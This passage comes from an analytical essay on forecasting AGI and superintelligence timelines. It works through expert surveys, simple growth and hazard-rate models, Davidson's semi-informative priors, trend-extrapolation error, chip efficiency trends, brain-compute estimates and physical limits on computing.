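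The date 2843 comes largely from the averaging. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents puts the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, while another puts it near 100%. If a quarter of a panel thinks the chance of full automation is close to zero until 2800, the panel's average can't rise above about 75% before then, however certain everyone else is. So 2843 reflects a sizeable minority who give full automation almost no chance for a very long time, and it shouldn't be read as the date when a typical researcher becomes fairly confident.

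Adamczewski's own analysis uses the median respondent in each year instead of the average, and pools the two questions as if they were one. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it mainly because it is convenient to calculate. His method also puts about a fifth of the probability after 2100, but a reader who prefers averages and trusts the FAOL question could reasonably put more than half there.

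The raw answers are easier to interpret, because they show how many individuals expect a long wait. These are the figures for respondents who named the number of years to a given probability:

| | Median wait for a 50% chance | 85th-percentile wait for a 50% chance | Median wait for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 200 years | 100 years |

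At least 15% of the people asked about FAOL in this way thought it wouldn't reach even odds for at least 200 years, so they do think it is likely to take centuries. Around 85% of those asked about HLMI thought it would reach even odds within 50 years, so few of them can have expected it to take centuries.

### From human level to superintelligence

Neither HLMI nor FAOL is superintelligence, but AI Impacts also asked 282 of the 2023 respondents about something closer to it, machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". Their median estimates, assuming HLMI exists at some point, were a 10% chance of such machines within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty.

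These figures allow a rough estimate of the date of superintelligence. If HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2110, and vastly better machines have a 60% chance of following within thirty years, then the chance of having them by 2140 is at least 48%. The chance is somewhat higher on these assumptions, because such machines could also follow HLMI by more than thirty years and still arrive by 2140. The estimate isn't reliable enough to carry much weight, since it mixes medians with averages and assumes that the second delay doesn't depend on the first. The survey question is also looser than superintelligence, since it counts machines that are only "vastly cheaper" than people. Still, the respondents' answers suggest that superintelligence might not become more likely than not until the next century, even though they expect HLMI by the middle of this one.

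AI Impacts also asked 299 of the respondents whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of these, 29% thought it likely, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest put the chance at about even. Many AI researchers, then, expect machines to match people but don't expect rapid, runaway improvement afterwards.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round, which included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

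For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This is a high standard for human-level AI but falls well short of superintelligence.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

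The date of 2050 is easy to misread. It applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, not one-half. The other dates need the same adjustment:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | about 80% |

Overall, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

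These products are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. For example, a panel might have three members. The first gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving this century, and a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century. The second says 80% and 50%, and the third says 99% and 20%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%. But the members' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 40% and about 20%, so the median is 27%. If the people most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, which seems natural, the error is smaller and may disappear.

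A second complication is that the panelists were forecasting whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the institute had presented an earlier forecast of what panelists would say as the probability of an event, and the institute reworded its report. The remaining 20% in the AGI question therefore covers several outcomes: AGI arrives after 2100, it never arrives, or it arrives and the panel can't agree that it has. The first outcome would fit a century-scale forecast, but the survey doesn't show how much of the 20% it accounts for.

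### Who actually expects it to take centuries?

A forecaster can leave a 20% chance after 2100 and still think an earlier date is likely. Even forecasters known for early dates leave some room for late ones. The AI Futures Project became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In the timelines forecast published with it, Eli Lifland gave 2030 as his median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, but he kept at least a 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

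The writer Martin Ford collected a better sample of long forecasts for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing, and 18 answered. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who let Ford use their names, gave the earliest and latest years, 2029 and 2200. The average was 2099. Seven of the 18, more than a third, named a year after 2100: three said 2118, two said 2168, one said 2188, and Brooks said 2200. All seven therefore thought AGI was at least as likely as not to take a century or more.

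Brooks is the clearest example of an expert who publicly predicts a wait of centuries. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked a panel of technologists in 2017, he answered that machines as intelligent and conscious as people were well over a hundred years away, and maybe many hundreds. He later moved his date from 2200 to 2300. He argues that when people see a machine do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has the broad competence of a person who can do the same thing.

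Hanson used a different method to reach an estimate of centuries. He informally asked AI researchers he met how far their own specialty had come towards human level in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10%, and at that pace reaching human level would take two to four centuries in total. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023 and also extrapolated without assuming any acceleration, which gave a median projection of 19 years. The two calculations are equally crude, but researchers now think they have covered far more of the distance to human level.

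Formal models can produce late dates too. Grace and colleagues cite a review of such models in which the earliest median date, 2052, comes from a model that compares computers with biological brains. Two others have medians later than 2100, and one based on research insights has a median later than 3000. In the same review, forecasts based on people's judgement have medians between 2039 and 2060. The late models draw mostly on general patterns in the history of technology and give little weight to recent progress in machine learning. Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on how informative one thinks recent progress is.

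Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long assumed that machines to rival human thought were probably hundreds of years away. In a 2023 interview he said that recent systems had badly shaken his beliefs, and that he now feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. This is only one man's opinion, and he described the change as traumatic, not as the result of a calculation. But he wasn't easily impressed, having spent decades arguing that thinking was much harder to mechanise than AI researchers supposed.

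### How many say never?

Few surveys offer "never" as an answer. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissued paper on a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents could tick a box saying the chance would never reach a given level. About 4% ticked it for 50%, and about 16% for 90%. Ticking it for 90% expresses doubt but doesn't rule out high-level machine intelligence, since a person can think it will probably arrive without ever being 90% sure.

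A much smaller poll from October 2026 produced almost the same figure. Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Four people, or 3.9%, said that AGI cannot be achieved, while 22.3% said that it already exists. Another question found that 12.7% thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, a category that includes both 2055 and 2300. Four people is a very small number to generalise from, and the poll defined AGI more loosely than LEAP did.

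In the AI Impacts data, the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Some people seem to have entered an enormous number to mean "never".

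## How does the arrival date depend on the rate of innovation?

Century-scale forecasts usually assume that innovation continues. This could mean that progress keeps its present pace, or only that it never quite stops. In the second case, superintelligence might never arrive, as simple arithmetic shows. The growth rates and gaps used in this arithmetic are illustrative.

### Steady progress

Suppose machines have to improve by a factor X, on whatever measure turns out to matter, before they count as superintelligent. If that measure grows at a constant rate g, the gap closes after

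T = ln X / g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A rate of 0.35 a year means a doubling about every two years, which is roughly Moore's law. A rate of 0.05 means a doubling about every 14 years.

| Gap | Years at g = 0.35 | Years at g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 20 | 138 |
| Millionfold | 39 | 276 |
| Billionfold | 59 | 414 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, so underestimating the gap by a factor of a thousand adds only 20 years at the faster rate. Dividing the growth rate by seven, however, makes the wait seven times as long. Even at the slow rate, a millionfold gap closes within three centuries, so someone who finds Kurzweil's dates far too early can consistently expect the same machines by 2300.

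### Fading progress

Now let the growth rate itself shrink, so that after t years it is g₀·e^(−λt). Here g₀ is the starting rate and λ sets how quickly it fades. Adding up the growth over T years gives a total log-improvement of

(g₀/λ)·(1 − e^(−λT))

which can never exceed g₀/λ, however long anyone waits. If ln X is larger than that, the gap never closes. For a millionfold gap and a starting rate of 0.35, the results are:

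| Growth rate halves every | Gap closes after |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 46 years |
| 50 years | 57 years |
| 30 years | 105 years |
| 28 years | 153 years |
| 25 years | never |

With a half-life of 25 years, machines level off at about 300,000 times their starting performance, a little under a third of the goal. Reaching the goal requires a half-life of at least just over 27 years. Near that threshold, lengthening the half-life by two or three years changes the outcome from no arrival to arrival next century.

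A century-scale forecast depends more on progress not fading too fast than on how fast it is now. A field that improves by a steady 5% a year reaches superhuman machine intellect, while one that starts seven times faster but halves its pace every 25 years does not. The starting speed also matters, because the limit is g₀/λ. If growth started at 0.40 instead of 0.35, even a 25-year half-life would allow arrival, after about 114 years. But steady progress could drop to a seventh of the 0.35 rate and still meet a 300-year deadline, a margin that does not exist if the rate keeps halving.

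Growth need not fade exponentially. Suppose the rate follows g₀/(1 + t/25), so that it halves in the first 25 years, again over the next 50, and again over the next 100. The total improvement then has no upper limit, and the millionfold gap closes after about 96 years. For the first 25 years, this path looks almost the same as the one on which superintelligence never arrives. It is therefore hard to tell from evidence that innovation has slowed, which a later section examines, whether superintelligence is late or out of reach.

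### When nobody knows the size of the gap

All of this arithmetic requires a value for X, which nobody knows. An alternative that doesn't need X is to estimate a *hazard rate*, the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. At a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of arrival within 300 years is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

This figure holds only if the work continues for all 300 years. If each year also carries a 0.2% chance that the work ends permanently, for example through a catastrophe or a lasting ban, the chance of arrival falls to about 63%. Waiting longer than 300 years wouldn't raise it beyond 71%, because the permanent stop would come first two times in seven.

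If the hazard starts at 0.5% a year but halves every 30 years along with the pace of research, the chance of arrival within 300 years is just under 20%, and arrival after that is very unlikely. Uncertainty about the hazard also lowers the chance. Someone who thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.9% or 0.1% has the same average, 0.5%, but should put the chance of arrival within 300 years at about 60%, because at 0.1% arrival would quite often take longer than three centuries.

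### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The 0.5% was an arbitrary choice. Tom Davidson tried to base such a number on history in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). He asked how likely someone should think AI research is to succeed by a given year if they had been isolated since it began in 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into it and that it hadn't succeeded. By success he meant AGI, programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. This is a demanding version of human-level AI, but it isn't superintelligence.

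He started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Under these assumptions, after n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, AI research had failed 64 times, so the chance of AGI was 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

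Davidson distrusted this result, with good reason. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The forecast also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

His generalised rule replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, 1/N, which is the chance of success in the first year as someone might reasonably have judged it before the work began. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

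1/(N + n/v)

where v controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next k years simplifies to k/(N + n + k − 1).

He chose N by comparing AGI with other things:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he suggested 1/300, which implies a 25% chance within a century of effort.
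- Developments that transformed work and society. He counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Since technological progress is much faster now than in most of the past, he got an upper limit of about 1/130 a year.
- Other transformative technologies that researchers are working on now. A high probability for each would predict more breakthroughs than anyone expects, so he set a limit of 1/100.
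- Notable mathematical conjectures. About one in 170 of the unsolved ones gets solved each year, but he considered this the least informative comparison.

Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The table shows what his choices imply if v is 1 and each calendar year since 1956 counts as one trial. He stopped at 2100, but the last column extends the same formula to three centuries after 2020.

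| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | AGI by 2320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% | 65% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% | 45% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 22% |

On his central choice, the odds would still be slightly worse than even after three more centuries of research. The choice of v also matters more over long periods. Setting it to 0.5 lowers the central figure for 2320 from 45% to about 36% but barely changes the figure for 2036.

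Changing the start date changes the forecast only modestly. Davidson considered starting the count in 2000 rather than 1956, because a brain's worth of computing power first became roughly affordable around then. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the probability of arrival by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people were already trying to automate their work, which would add thousands of failed trials if every year counted equally. Because much less research and invention happened in an ancient year than in a modern one, Davidson weighted the years by technological progress. The years before 1956 then amounted to about 139 trials, and the probability by 2036 was still 3.1%.

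### Counting research instead of years

If each calendar year is one trial, a year of intense research counts the same as a year with hardly any. To make the forecast depend on effort, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He reasoned that each 1% improvement in the technology has about the same chance of producing AGI. This assumption is suitable when the required effort is uncertain by several powers of ten.

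On this definition, a field whose workforce grows at a constant exponential rate completes a constant number of trials each year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years, growth of 3% a year gives a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Growth of 11%, which Davidson thought closest to the recent trend, gives 7.9%, and 21% gives 11%. But if the workforce stops growing, each 1% increase in cumulative research effort takes longer than the one before, so the yearly chance of AGI falls. Three centuries of constant effort would produce far fewer trials than three centuries of growth, and a research workforce can't outgrow the population indefinitely unless it includes machines.

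He also tried counting 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, which gave a central estimate of 15% by 2036. For his overall estimates he combined the three kinds of trial and put some weight on AGI being impossible:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central figure for 2036 is about twice the estimate based on calendar years alone. For 2100, it is barely higher than the 18% that Open Philanthropy's shorter summary gave for the calendar-year version. The difference in 2100 is small partly because Davidson assumed that the fast growth in researchers and in spending on computation would not last beyond 2036, and partly because of the weight he gave to impossibility.

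### Objections to the priors

Davidson's estimate of 20% by 2100 is far below the 80% that the median LEAP expert gave in 2026. Most of the disagreement must come from evidence he chose to leave out. He estimated the odds as an imaginary recluse would, knowing nothing about what AI systems can do, and he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. He meant the figures as a starting point for people to adjust, so it would be a mistake to quote them as a forecast today. The omission also makes the near-term figures too high in one respect, because the model allows AGI to appear next year however far current systems are from it. If no AGI existed by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 drops from 8% to 4.6%.

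A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic objection that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so the first trial has no sensible probability and the method is useless. This seems too harsh. The trials are a way to spread probability over time, and Davidson mostly chose N by asking how likely success would be within 50 or 100 years of serious effort, which is a meaningful question. But the answer is still a judgement, and he thought people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. In the table of calendar-year results, a factor of three in either direction moves the chance of success by 2320 from 45% to 65% or 22%.

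The simple model's constant yearly chance of success is also unrealistic, because research projects usually have to complete several steps, which makes success almost impossible in the first year and more likely later. Davidson tested a version with ten steps in sequence, keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. In this version, the yearly chance starts much lower, overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years, and then stays within a factor of two of it. This is reassuring only for someone who doesn't know how many steps remain, since anyone with good reason to think that most of them remain should expect a longer wait.

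The same comparisons with past technologies could also be applied to many other speculative ones. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the work, suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson set a limit of 1/100 to stop the method from predicting too many such advances at once, but he had little confidence in the exact value. As a better check, he proposed collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and seeing how well the method would have predicted them, which he listed as future work.

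### How far can anyone extend a trend?

Davidson's method ignores trends in performance. For some technologies there are decades of data on cost, and these allow a direct test of how quickly an extrapolation goes wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the log-cost changes by an average amount μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock n of typical size K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs continue from the higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

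To forecast τ years ahead, take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it. For the simplest version of the model, Farmer and Lafond derived the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K²:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first factor corrects for estimating K from the same data, and is close to 1 for long records. In the bracket, the term τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope of the trend, which moves the forecast further off each year. This second source of error is larger once the lead time exceeds the length of the record.

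As an illustration, take a technology that improves at 0.05 a year with typical yearly shocks of 0.06, and a forecaster with 30 years of data. Leaving out the small correction factor, the typical errors are:

| Lead time | Typical error in cost | Share of squared error from the misjudged trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | factor of 1.2 | 25% |
| 30 years | factor of 1.6 | 50% |
| 100 years | factor of 3.5 | 77% |
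| 300 years | factor of 31 | 91% |

At this rate the technology would improve more than three-million-fold over the 300 years, so even an error of a factor of 31 is comparatively small. The point forecast for a millionfold improvement is 276 years, with a typical error of about 65 years. At long lead times, the error in the date grows roughly in proportion to the wait. If the model held for centuries, we could quite safely predict that such a technology would arrive within centuries, but we could not predict the decade.

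Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The model correctly predicted how errors grew with lead time only after Farmer and Lafond accounted for the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. Without that adjustment, the formula underestimated squared errors by about half. The adjustment raises the typical error in the 276-year example to nearly 90 years.

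The cost of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. One forecast was that it would probably keep falling, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as they had in 2013. A single expected price would not have shown that risk.

This is impressive for a model that contains no information about how the technologies work, but it supports a century-scale forecast less than it first appears to. The main tests stop at 20 years. Farmer and Lafond found that including lead times of up to 73 years made little difference, but very few of their records are that long. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at lead times beyond about 11 years. They also suggested that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less, since studies of computing over longer periods had found that the growth rate itself was increasing.

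The selection of technologies is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the original 66 because those 13 showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Dropping them is reasonable for studying how improving technologies behave, but a forecaster at the beginning of the record wouldn't have known which ones to drop. The formula also assumes a constant μ, so it measures uncertainty about a trend that continues and puts no probability on a steady decline in μ that leaves machines permanently short of the goal.

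Measuring progress by production instead of years doesn't seem to improve forecasts much. Under Wright's law, costs fall as total production to date grows, so a stagnant industry would stop improving. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time and found that their errors were similar in size and nearly always in the same direction.

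### The missing measurement

None of these models allows for machines speeding up the research that improves them. If machines do this, g would rise as the gap closes, and the dates in the first table would be too late. The models also mostly treat each technology separately, although a war or a long depression could slow computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology at once. Davidson's model ends at AGI, so anyone using it for superintelligence has to add another delay of unknown length.

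The largest omission is how much computing must grow to produce superintelligence. Farmer and Lafond could test their forecasts because cost is measurable. There is no comparable record of how far machines are from superintelligence, and transistor counts are a poor substitute for one, as Thorstad argued. Even someone who knew exactly how fast computing would grow would have to guess how much growth is enough.

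The guess about the size of the gap can matter more than the growth rate. Suppose progress runs at a steady 0.05 for 300 years, for a total improvement of about 3.3 million times. A forecaster who thinks the gap is between a thousandfold and a trillionfold, with equal weight on each power of ten, should put the chance of closing it at about 39%. If the forecaster raises the upper end to a billion billion, the chance falls to about 23% with the same rate of innovation.

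Whole brain emulation offers a partial way around this, because a working brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence, if computers can reproduce what brains do. Estimates of that amount differ by many powers of ten, as they did at the Thinking Machines workshop Vinge described, but they put an upper limit on X for human-level AI. No superintelligence exists to provide a similar limit for the progress from human-level AI to superintelligence.

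## Have computing, AI and robotics kept improving, and how far can they go?

Computers have improved exponentially for more than sixty years. But chipmakers are running out of ways to shrink transistors, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from a surge in spending that can't last long. Superintelligence could still emerge within centuries, because slower progress could be enough and, on the most careful estimate, a single chip may already match the computing power of a human brain.

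### Moore's law and AI chips

Gordon Moore made his famous forecast for only ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. Each point was the number of components on a chip at which the cost per component was lowest. The number was doubling every year, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975. When 1975 came he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. By then the forecast was becoming a target that the industry organised itself to meet, which helps explain why it held for so long. (An ever-growing research effort also helped, and a later section covers it.)

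Transistors are still shrinking, but much more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, names its manufacturing processes N5, N3, N2 and so on. Shilov, in *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, put the gain in density at about 30% from N5 to N3 and 15% from N3 to N2, which was due to enter mass production in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives a 20% gain for A14, N2's full successor, due in 2028. At 20% every three years, density would double about every 11 years, whereas at Moore's revised pace it would nearly triple in three years. The industry analysts Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, wrote that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl".

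The chips that run AI have nevertheless kept improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. These are the main rates:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, N2 to A14 | 6% | 11 years |
| Power efficiency of TSMC's processes, 2018 to 2028 | 15% | 5 years |
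| Speed of an AI chip | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 40% | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |

The 15% comes from *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* (Tom's Hardware), the 36% from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman), and the 40% from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024).

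The chips can improve faster than the process that makes them because designers have specialised them for the arithmetic that AI needs. Designers have also switched to less precise numbers, from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now sometimes 4. The size of a simple multiplying circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the precision makes it about four times smaller. This source of improvement is nearly used up, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

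The price figure reflects uneven growth. Performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figure also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. But the growth rate is about the same over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which works out to about 49% a year over nine years.

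### How much computing does a brain do?

In 1992, the experts at the Thinking Machines workshop disagreed by a factor of ten million about how much computing power would match a brain. The most careful later attempt to estimate this is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) a machine performs each second.

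He put the most trust in counting the operations a computer would need to imitate the brain's signalling. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Each one passes a signal perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, imitating the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He argued that learning and the brain's other signalling processes would not add much to this.

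Carlsmith also tried three other methods:

- He compared the retina and the visual cortex with artificial systems that do similar work, then scaled up to the whole brain. He gave this less weight, because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how typical the retina is.
- He used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy cost for some kinds of computing.
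- He looked briefly at how much information the brain's parts can send one another, but didn't check those estimates.

Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He stressed that he isn't a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. He also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates.

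Current machines have already reached these figures. An Nvidia H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). That matches Carlsmith's best guess for one brain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. It therefore has the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains on the best guess, 15,000 at the top of the 10^13 to 10^17 range, and more than one even if a brain needs 10^21 operations a second.

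So hardware parity probably arrived before 2020. Moravec's 1992 forecast that it was ten to forty years away has held up well. But as Carlsmith expected, parity alone didn't produce human-level AI. His estimates assume plenty of memory and fast connections between the parts, which real computers often lack, and they also assume the right software. With machine learning, finding that software takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network he cited used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but about 10^19 to train.

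Kurzweil's forecasts relied heavily on the date when computers would match brains, and critics could once object that this date might be a century off. Anyone who objects that way now has to argue that neurons compute far more than Carlsmith supposed, or that software is the obstacle.

### Does physics leave room for superhuman machines?

The best-known physical limit on computing is *Landauer's principle*. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

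E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The reason is that a bit which could have been 0 or 1 ends up as 0 in either case. The computer then has fewer possible states, and since total entropy can't fall, its surroundings have to take up the difference as heat.

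Carlsmith's upper limit for the brain uses this principle. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation that matters erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second. He found arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight.

Real chips operate far above the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated how much better they could become without a fundamental change in technology. The technology in question is CMOS, the standard way of building digital circuits out of silicon transistors. They found two main costs:

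1. *Switching transistors.* To work reliably, a transistor needs at least ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy. They allowed between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch, and between 30 and 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation.
2. *Charging wires.* The energy this takes is the capacitance per metre of wire, times the length of each wire, times the number of wires, times the square of the voltage. The capacitance has hardly changed in 15 years, so most of the possible savings come from shorter wires and lower voltages.

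They then repeatedly drew random values from the plausible range for each quantity and looked at the spread of the results. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, or about 2.9 × 10^14 at 16-bit precision, which is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

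A 207-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years from 2023, chips would improve that much in about 15 years. At the slower rate of TSMC's manufacturing improvements, they would take about 37 years. In either case, the present method of making chips will probably stop getting more efficient in well under a century.

But that ceiling is high enough for machines to far outdo brains in raw computing. The table shows the power needed to match one human brain, leaving out cooling and other equipment:

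| Brain's computing, in FLOP/s | Power with H100s | Power at the limit of CMOS |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 700 watts | 3.4 watts |
| 10^17 (top of his plausible range) | 70 kilowatts | 340 watts |
| 10^21 (less than 10% likely to be too low) | 700 megawatts | 3.4 megawatts |

If the best guess of the brain's computing is right, chips at the CMOS limit could match it using less power than the brain's 20 watts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that superintelligence needs a million times as much computing as a brain. It would then need about 700 megawatts with H100s, which is less than the largest computing sites now draw, and only 3.4 megawatts with chips at the limit. Physical limits would be an obstacle only if superintelligence needed vastly more computing than this, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much it needs.

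The CMOS limit isn't the ultimate physical limit either. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out analogue and optical computing, carbon nanotubes and designs that combine memory with processing. They also left out *reversible computing*, in which a computer never erases information, so its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for such computations. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that, as far as anyone knows, they have no fundamental energy limit in classical physics, and that a commercial chip from 2012 already used a related idea in its clock to cut its energy use by 24%. But that chip is far from a general-purpose reversible computer, which would require engineers to redesign the hardware from the transistors up.

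Electricity also adds to the cost of computing. Running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips keep getting cheaper and electricity doesn't, electricity will become the larger expense, and cheaper chips will then barely reduce the cost of computing.

### Better chips, more money and better algorithms

The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, that gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, which roughly accounts for the whole increase. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and about a quarter from better performance per dollar.

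Counting chips gives a slightly different split. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about the limits of scaling, compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026. The number of chips rises from 24,000 to between 400,000 and 500,000, and each chip is about eight times as fast. This makes better chips look more important, but the newer chips are also much more expensive, so part of the gain in speed comes from extra spending.

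Spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $276 trillion in ten years, more than the world produces in a year. Long before then, growth in AI spending has to slow to nearer the growth rate of the economy.

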